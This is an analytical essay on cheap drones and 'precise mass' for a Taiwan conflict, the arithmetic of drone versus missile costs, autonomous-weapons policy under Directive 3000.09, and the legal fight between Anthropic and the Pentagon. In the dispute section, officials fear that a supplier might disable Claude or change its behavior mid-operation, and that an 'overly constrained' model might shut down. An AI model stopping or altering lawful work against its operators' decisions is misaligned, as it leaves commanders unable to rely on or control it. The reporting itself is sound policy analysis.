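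Other orders are small so far. AEVEX, another manufacturer, won a $41 million contract for one-way attack drones in August (Singsit, 2026, *AEVEX wins $41m contract for one-way attack drones*). *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a $9 million contract for Machina, a robotics company, to prove that it can build LUCAS at remote sites. A factory near the front would shorten the supply line for finished drones, but it would still need deliveries of engines, electronics and explosives.

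### The case for precise mass

In *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report, Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for buying many more such weapons. They want the United States to be ready within two years to defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan. They argue that factories cannot produce enough exquisite weapons by then, but could produce enough drones, cheap cruise missiles and sensors. In their view, these systems, used alongside the advanced weapons the United States already has, could deter or defeat an invasion.

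They want the Pentagon to put delivery dates ahead of cost and quality and to accept that some investments will fail. They also want it to order LUCAS in large numbers at once, perhaps from several factories, as the government ordered Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War.

Many of those who make this case have a stake in it. Michael Horowitz, one of the report's five authors, helped plan Replicator as a Pentagon official. The study group that advised the authors included several investors and people from Anduril and from Saronic, which makes unmanned boats. Hicks, also a member, is a company director and adviser in the private sector. The authors alone are responsible for the report, and a foundation paid for it. Still, their optimism about cheap weapons would be easier to trust if the group had included a prominent skeptic.

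Anduril's Christian Brose has defended Replicator in public too, and Anduril sold drones to the program. Companies on the other side, which make expensive missiles, also gain if the Pentagon decides that only expensive missiles are good enough, and they have much larger contracts to protect. It makes sense to give little weight to what either side promises and more to what it has delivered.

### Whether cheap weapons can arrive sooner

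The claim about exquisite weapons is the best supported. A Tomahawk missile or THAAD interceptor ordered today will not arrive within two years, and the war with Iran has left fewer in stock. But some advanced weapons will arrive sooner. For example, CSIS expects the stock of JASSM cruise missiles to recover by mid-2027.

The claim also depends on the two-year deadline. Doshi and colleagues base it on China's aim of being able to take Taiwan by 2027, but that aim doesn't mean China has decided to attack. If war came in 2032, the new missile factories might be running, and the drones bought in 2026 might be obsolete.

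The evidence that cheap weapons can arrive quickly is mixed. One Russian factory makes as many as 5,500 Shahed-type drones a month, according to FlightGlobal. At that rate, it would take about a week to make as many attack drones as the 1,300 that the Pentagon delivered to the Middle East. So a country with less industry than the United States can build such drones in huge numbers, though Russia has been at war for years and buys many parts from China.

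Replicator is less encouraging, and so is the first Drone Dominance contest. In August, Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that component shortages had slowed deliveries from the contest's eleven winners. The same month, Doshi and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the money Congress had provided for precise mass was unspent. They blame a government shutdown and disputes within the administration, among other causes. This suggests that the United States could move faster, but also that the Pentagon's slow procedures delay even cheap weapons.

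Parts are a harder problem than procedures, because many come from China. A drone maker can assemble its product in Ohio and still depend on Chinese motors, magnets and batteries. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone.

Suppose an American factory makes 10,000 drones a month and has a three-month stock of Chinese motors. If China stops selling motors on the first day of a war, the factory can make only 30,000 more drones, however many workers and assembly lines it has. Doshi and colleagues therefore recommend stockpiling parts that take a long time to obtain and paying companies to set up second sources. The Pentagon has also pledged to lend Performance Drone Works $820 million to make parts in the United States, according to Law360's *DOD Pledges $820M Loan For Drone Parts Manufacturing*. The loan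 is nearly as large as the Drone Dominance budget.

China would probably remain ahead in any contest to build the most drones, but this would matter less in a first invasion because the two sides would need drones for different purposes. China has to carry an army across the strait in a limited number of ships, which it cannot replace in a week. The defenders need only enough weapons to sink those ships. But Chinese drones could attack the launch sites, and cheap interceptors could shoot down the defenders' drones. If the war went on for a year, the difference in factory output would matter much more.

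### Whether they could stop an invasion fleet

Doshi and colleagues do not say how many cheap weapons would be enough, so the last step of their argument is the least certain. Much depends on the weapons' range. They say LUCAS has a range of about 2,000 kilometers and a payload of 50 to 150 kilograms. But Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, points out that SpektreWorks has published no detailed specifications for it. Parsch thinks LUCAS is most likely an armed version of the company's FLM 136 target drone, for which FlightGlobal gives a range of 350 nautical miles, or about 650 kilometers. The range and payload that Doshi and colleagues give for LUCAS may be those of the Iranian drone it is based on.

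With a range of 2,000 kilometers, LUCAS could easily reach Taiwan from Okinawa. If its range were 650 kilometers, it could barely reach Taiwan's nearest coast, about 600 kilometers away, and could not reach an invasion fleet in the strait beyond. Neither range is enough to reach Taiwan from Guam. With the shorter range, American forces would have to launch from ships, from Taiwan itself, or from nearby Japanese or Philippine islands. Many Chinese missiles can reach those places, and the islands would need stocks of drones before the war. The plan is possible because small launchers are easier to hide than aircraft, but it would still be risky.

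LUCAS may also be slower than Russia's drones, since the FLM 136 cruises at only about 100 kilometers an hour. To hit a moving ship, it would need new information during the flight or its own sensor, and either would raise its price. *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the Army is nevertheless considering such targets.

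Jamming makes finding the ship harder. Doshi and colleagues warn that electronic warfare might make GPS-guided bombs difficult to use around Taiwan, and a drone that relies on GPS would have the same problem. A drone that could recognize a ship by itself would need neither GPS nor a radio link near the end of its flight. But it might mistake a fishing boat or a neutral freighter for a landing ship, and nobody could call it back.

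A cheap drone also does less damage when it hits. The LRASM antiship missile carries a warhead of about 450 kilograms, while a drone with a 50-kilogram warhead would be more likely to start a fire or wreck a radar than to sink a large ship. Such damage could still be enough against the civilian ferries China uses in exercises, which have little protection and carry vehicles full of fuel.

The Congressional Research Service questions whether small drones can cope with bad weather, as well as whether they have enough range. Strong winds hamper both small drones and landing craft, so China would presumably choose a calm week for an invasion. Weather is therefore a bigger problem for drones in a blockade, which could last through the winter.

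### Cost per target destroyed

The usual comparison sets a $35,000 drone against a missile that costs millions. This says little by itself, because one missile may do the work of many drones. If a weapon costs $c$, each one fired has a chance $p$ of hitting, and a target takes $n$ hits to destroy, then on average

$$\text{cost per target}=\frac{c\times n}{p}$$

The missile prices below are the ones CSIS uses, and $35,000 is the usual price of LUCAS. The prices of the drone with a ship sensor and the low-cost cruise missile are assumptions, as are all the chances and the numbers of hits. The 10 percent chance for a basic drone is roughly the rate that Ukraine's long-range drones achieve against Russia.

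| Target and weapon | Price | Chance of a hit | Hits needed | Weapons used | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tank: JASSM | $2.6 million | 80% | 1 | 1.25 | $3.3 million |
| Fuel tank: LUCAS | $35,000 | 10% | 2 | 20 | $700,000 |
| Landing ship: LRASM | $3 million | 50% | 2 | 4 | $12 million |
| Landing ship: low-cost cruise missile | $300,000 | 30% | 4 | 13 | $4 million |
| Landing ship: drone with sensor, good case | $100,000 | 10% | 5 | 50 | $5 million |
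| Landing ship: drone with sensor, bad case | $100,000 | 5% | 10 | 200 | $20 million |

Against the fuel tank, the drone is much cheaper even though nine out of ten miss. Against the ship, which weapon is cheaper depends on the assumptions. Halving the drone's chance of hitting and doubling the number of hits needed quadruples its cost per ship, from less than half the LRASM's to considerably more. If a ship requires ten hits, the $100,000 drone is cheaper only when more than about 8 percent of the drones hit.

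The low-cost cruise missile does well in the table because it is moderately priced and more likely to get through. The Air Force and Navy are both developing such missiles, and the House Appropriations Committee proposed $836 million for low-cost munitions from new suppliers. The missiles may suit the Pacific better than slow drones if manufacturers can add the range and sensors needed there while keeping the price down.

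The table treats each drone's chance of hitting as fixed, but it would depend on how many drones arrived together. Suppose a ship can shoot down 30 drones in one attack, and half of the rest hit. If 200 drones arrived in ten groups of 20, and the crew had time to reload between groups, none would hit. If 40 arrived at once, five would hit. A large stock is therefore of little use against ships unless American forces can launch many drones at once from places within range.

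Delivery date may matter more than price. If a $3 million missile will not be delivered until 2030, and the only way to attack a ship in 2028 is to spend $20 million on cheap drones, the drones could be worth buying.

### Using cheap and advanced weapons together

Doshi and colleagues, like Brose, recommend a "high-low" mix of expensive, advanced weapons and cheap ones, and Pentagon officials described Replicator as a supplement to the advanced weapons. Cheap weapons can make scarce ones more effective, so the mix is more than a compromise between two groups of manufacturers.

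Suppose the ship in the example uses up its defenses on 30 drones, which cost $3 million in total, and each LRASM then has a 90 percent chance of hitting instead of 50 percent. Two hits now take about 2.2 missiles on average, and the total cost per ship falls from $12 million to $9.7 million. The saving in missiles is more valuable than the saving in money, because the 450 LRASMs in the CSIS war games could destroy about 200 ships with the drones, compared with about 110 without them.

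Real crews would be harder to fool, since they might use guns or jammers against the drones and save their missiles. It would also be difficult to time slow drones and fast missiles to arrive within minutes of each other. But even if the drones only forced the fleet to keep its radars on, the ships would be easier to find.

The Pentagon is still buying advanced weapons. *Army inks $1.2B contract with Lockheed for Precision Strike Missile* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a September order for a version that can hit moving ships. This $1.2 billion order for one type of missile exceeds the whole Drone Dominance budget. Cheap and advanced weapons may end up competing for the same money, as the congressman who questioned Hicks feared. Drones would be as easy to cut a few at a time as missiles have been.

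### Technology and numbers

Supporters of precise mass have given up one part of the old faith in technology, the belief that a few excellent weapons can replace many ordinary ones. They expect to lose large numbers of machines, and they have learned from the war in Ukraine that a country needs to replace its losses quickly.

The newer drone programs keep other parts of the earlier approach. Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's unmanned programs, has promised to "out-innovate, out-build, and out-adapt any adversary", although China is the country best placed to build drones. Like the Third Offset, the programs also depend on software that does not yet work reliably in heavy jamming. Their hardware may be simpler than that of exquisite weapons, but finding a ship among hundreds of others and coordinating a large attack are still technically difficult.

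A military can also buy cheap weapons without planning for a long war. *Out of Ammo* is about preparing to defeat an attack on Taiwan within the next two years, and most of its recommendations would help in the first battle. Some, such as second suppliers for parts and multiyear orders, would also help later. The paper warns that the one-time money from 2025 could disappear and leave the new factories without work, which is roughly what happened to missile production after the Cold War.

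Drones are also poorly suited to large stockpiles because, as the war in Ukraine has shown, they go out of date quickly. The Pentagon could buy 5,000 a month for five years instead of buying 300,000 in 2027 and storing them. The total cost would be about the same if the price per drone didn't change, and the orders would keep the factory open. Fewer drones would be ready on the first day of a war, but the factory could build newer models and would already have workers, suppliers and a production line if the war lasted.

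## Human control of weapons in a long war

Supporters of cheap autonomous weapons often also claim that a war with China or Russia would force the United States to let machines choose what to attack. They argue that the enemy would jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, that there would be more machines than people to operate them, and that some decisions would have to be made faster than anybody could make them. These arguments are partly true, but a drone can fly itself or follow a target on its own without deciding what to attack.

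### Who chooses the target

Under remote control, a pilot steers a drone until it hits something. With more autonomy, a person chooses the target and the weapon completes the attack alone, either by flying to fixed coordinates or by following an object the person marked on a screen. With still more autonomy, the weapon searches an area and attacks a target that nobody chose beforehand.

The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if a person watches it and can stop it.

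| | Who picks the target | If the radio link fails | Evidence from Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A pilot, until impact | The drone usually misses | Most attack drones |
| Completing a chosen attack | A person, before the final approach or before launch | The weapon continues | Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 |
| Selection by the machine | Software, after launch | The weapon continues | Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

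Paul Scharre, now at CNAS, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and that the drones do not cooperate with one another.

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, but the drones could keep flying after losing the signal and use their cameras to identify and prioritize targets. These capabilities are already close to the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

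The V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. This claim about the drone's abilities comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy in the war, and doesn't establish how often the drone has chosen its own targets or how often it chose badly.

Cheap weapons and machine selection of targets have mostly developed separately. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, long before the term "precise mass" was in use. The LRASM, an expensive missile, can use its own sensors to distinguish the ship its crew has chosen from others in a group. Most of the cheap drones in Ukraine are flown remotely by human pilots.

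### Jamming, numbers and speed

Jamming is the best documented of the three problems. An essay in War on the Rocks, by someone who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy, argues that electronic warfare in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons necessary. But jamming only blocks steering by radio, so it doesn't affect the many Russian drones near the front that are guided through optical fibers. A drone aimed at a fuel depot doesn't need a link, because the depot doesn't move, although the drone does need a way to navigate without GPS. If a pilot can see a moving tank before the signal fails, software can finish the attack.

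That leaves moving targets that nobody can see as the weapon approaches. Suppose American forces launch slow drones from Okinawa to attack a landing fleet near Taiwan. The flight takes four hours, and the fleet moves at 30 kilometers an hour. When the drones arrive, the fleet could be anywhere within 120 kilometers of its position at launch, an area of about 45,000 square kilometers. If jamming blocks updates, the drones must search for ships and select which ones to attack.

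Autonomous weapons would also make mistakes, and the share of their choices that were wrong would depend heavily on what else was at sea. Suppose the software recognizes 95 percent of landing ships and mistakes 2 percent of other vessels for them. Among 100 landing ships and 900 other vessels, it would pick out 95 landing ships and 18 others, so about one choice in six would be wrong. In a blockade with ten warships among 990 other vessels, equally accurate software would pick out nine or ten warships and about 20 others, so two thirds of its choices would be wrong. China's use of civilian ferries would make mistakes more likely, since a ferry carrying tanks looks much like one carrying cars.

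The shortage of operators is less serious than it sounds, at least for short-range drones, because the drones do not all fly at once. If one crew can fly ten a day, 700 crews could fly the nearly 7,000 a day that Russia was using in early 2026. At four people per crew, that is 2,800 people, a small share of an army of hundreds of thousands.

A mass attack on a fleet is harder to keep under human control. If 60 drones have to arrive together and each needs a pilot for the whole flight, the attack takes 60 pilots. But if software does the flying, and a person needs 30 seconds to choose a target from each drone's camera picture, six people could choose all 60 targets in five minutes. So the shortage of pilots is mainly a reason to automate the flying. But those six people would need working links to the drones at the end of the flight, where jamming is likely to be heaviest.

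Speed matters most in defense. A missile flying just above the water at 300 meters a second reaches a ship 100 seconds after it appears 30 kilometers away, and one three times as fast takes about 33 seconds. Several may come at once from different directions. Warships' defenses have therefore had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, though crews have seldom used them in combat. Such modes cause accidents. In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

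Attackers usually have more time to decide than defenders do. An officer can take ten minutes to decide whether to send a drone on a four-hour flight.

This suggests that the United States could buy and use cheap weapons in large numbers while people still chose the targets. It would give up some capability, chiefly mass attacks on moving ships through heavy jamming. Even in those attacks, a commander might choose a particular fleet and leave the choice of ship to the drones.

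### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Whether that counts as human control depends on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The directive sets out which weapons need an extra review. It bans no particular type of weapon, as Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains. Many people inside the Pentagon had believed that it prohibited autonomous weapons.

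Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships from sudden attack are exempt. The 2012 version also dealt with jamming. It barred unmanned semi-autonomous weapons that had lost their link from attacking anything an operator had not already selected.

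The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Nobody has formally defined the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A gun that shoots down rockets over an empty desert, for example, needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an outsider to say that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

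Just Security describes a case that the definitions do not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose. The same problem would arise with the landing fleet near Taiwan, after four hours instead of 20 minutes.

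No report has shown the United States fielding an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, though the Pentagon has not flatly denied doing so. For some weapons, the main barrier to such autonomy is policy. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate attacks, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to strike.

President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, gave the secretary of war until September 3 to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update was meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum also keeps commanders personally accountable and requires the department to end contracts with companies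 that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, according to Small Wars Journal.

The directive covers weapons, but AI can also influence an attack long before anyone fires. During the Iran war, software automated or advised on some of the steps before and after a strike. American forces hit about 333 targets a day in the 39-day campaign. If software had proposed all of them, seven officers, each working eight hours a day, could have given every target a ten-minute check, so people could still have chosen every target at that pace. But an officer who gets 30 seconds for each may end up approving whatever the software suggests, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous.

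### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The revision came during a legal fight over whether an AI company could forbid the military to use its product in autonomous weapons. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

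In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put the phrase "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts. The two positions differed greatly because American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so lawful uses would include any such weapon that had passed the reviews in Directive 3000.09.

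Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on March 3.

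Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, that it wanted an approval role in operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception to the limits. A commander would have good reason not to depend on such a call in battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. News reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

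Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for the company under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic had no way to reach or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of its kind. Lin also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here". She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, though she said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

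On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it does not work. The majority held that good intentions were no defense. It reasoned that even if Anthropic had no remote off switch, the company shaped each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

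Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not apply to a company that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and becoming a national security threat.

The courts disagree about why the government acted, but both rulings can stand because the two laws define a risk differently. For now, the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems but let Anthropic do other business with the government and its contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had already moved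 about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The majority's point about new versions would matter more in a long war than in a short one. If weapons in Ukraine stay at their best for only about two weeks, an army depends on whoever writes the updates, and a supplier that objected to the war could do real harm by stopping them. But the Pentagon would depend on any other AI company in the same way, and it tests each new version of Claude before using it. Excluding a supplier also leaves the Pentagon fewer alternatives if another fails, as it found after its missile makers merged.

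The case has less to do with cheap drones than the phrase "autonomous weapons" suggests, because a drone can recognize a ship without a large language model. Such a model is more likely to help choose targets at a headquarters, and Directive 3000.09 is least clear about that use.

### Escalation and restraint

Scharre worries that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". Stock trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden crashes, so exchanges now suspend trading when prices move too violently. No outside authority can suspend fighting between two armies, so if each side's weapons reacted to the other's, a skirmish could grow before either government understood what was happening. Scharre expects fighting on that scale to be several decades away.

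He thinks people are especially valuable in a crisis because they can follow vague orders. A government can tell an officer to use force in self-defense but not to start a war, and the officer will probably understand. People can also doubt their instruments. In 1983 a new Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system because it was new, and he thought nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even.

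The comparison with markets is imperfect, because weapons have to travel. Two governments can talk during a drone's four-hour flight, but missiles, cyberattacks and aircraft that meet at close range leave much less time. American forces would gain a lot from speed when hunting mobile missile launchers, which can fire and drive away within minutes. But China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Software used to hunt its launchers might destroy part of China's nuclear force without anyone having decided to do so, and China might not see such an attack as part of a limited war.

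Opponents of restraint argue that the enemy may not exercise it. Robert Work, who promoted the Third Offset, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Hegseth has said that the department will not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". The appeals court majority took seriously his warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

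They are right that a limit puts a side at a disadvantage if only that side observes it, but the size of the disadvantage varies a great deal. A ship whose crew had to approve each shot at a missile might sink. A rule against letting slow attack drones select their own targets would be a much smaller disadvantage, because people can choose most of those targets in advance. Fast decisions can also hurt the side that makes them. In the blockade example, two thirds of the drones' choices would be wrong, and the countries that owned the damaged freighters might turn against the United States. Scharre does not want to ban autonomous weapons everywhere, and he accepts that competition will push people out of some decisions.

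An agreement that bound both sides would remove much of the disadvantage of keeping humans in control of weapons, but the United Nations talks have not produced one. In 2013 the countries that belong to a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. In 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026. In 2025 the experts were still discussing a draft text, including its definitions. The main goals remained unmet in July 2026, according to Just Security.

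Defining autonomous weapons is an obstacle to limiting them. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* observes that many existing weapons fit more than one of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their mode. Checking compliance would be at least as hard. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval, and their owner could change that after the inspectors left.

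### People in a war of machines

Even if machines chose every target, a long war would probably still need large numbers of people. *Ghost in the Machine* argues that when two technologically equal countries fight for their survival, each keeps escalating until only mass manpower can decide the war. Leaders may find a war easier to start if they expect to lose mostly machines. They may also find it harder to end, because human suffering affects political will more than losing equipment does. Each side would therefore still try to kill the other's people. Scharre reaches much the same conclusion about how wars end.

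Predictions that robots would replace soldiers have been too optimistic. In 2017 John Bassett, a British intelligence analyst, expected the American armed forces to have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. The forces had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, and the Pentagon's Replicator program had delivered only hundreds of machines by its 2025 deadline.

The essay is less convincing when it links the shrinking of Western forces to confidence in technology. The U.S. Army met its 2024 recruiting goal only after lowering it from 65,000 to 55,000. Drones did not cause the shortage of recruits, though they may have made it easier for officials to accept.

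Letting machines choose targets would reduce the need for drone pilots, but not for the mechanics, the drivers who bring drones to the front, or the programmers who update them. It would do little to reduce the need for infantry to hold towns.
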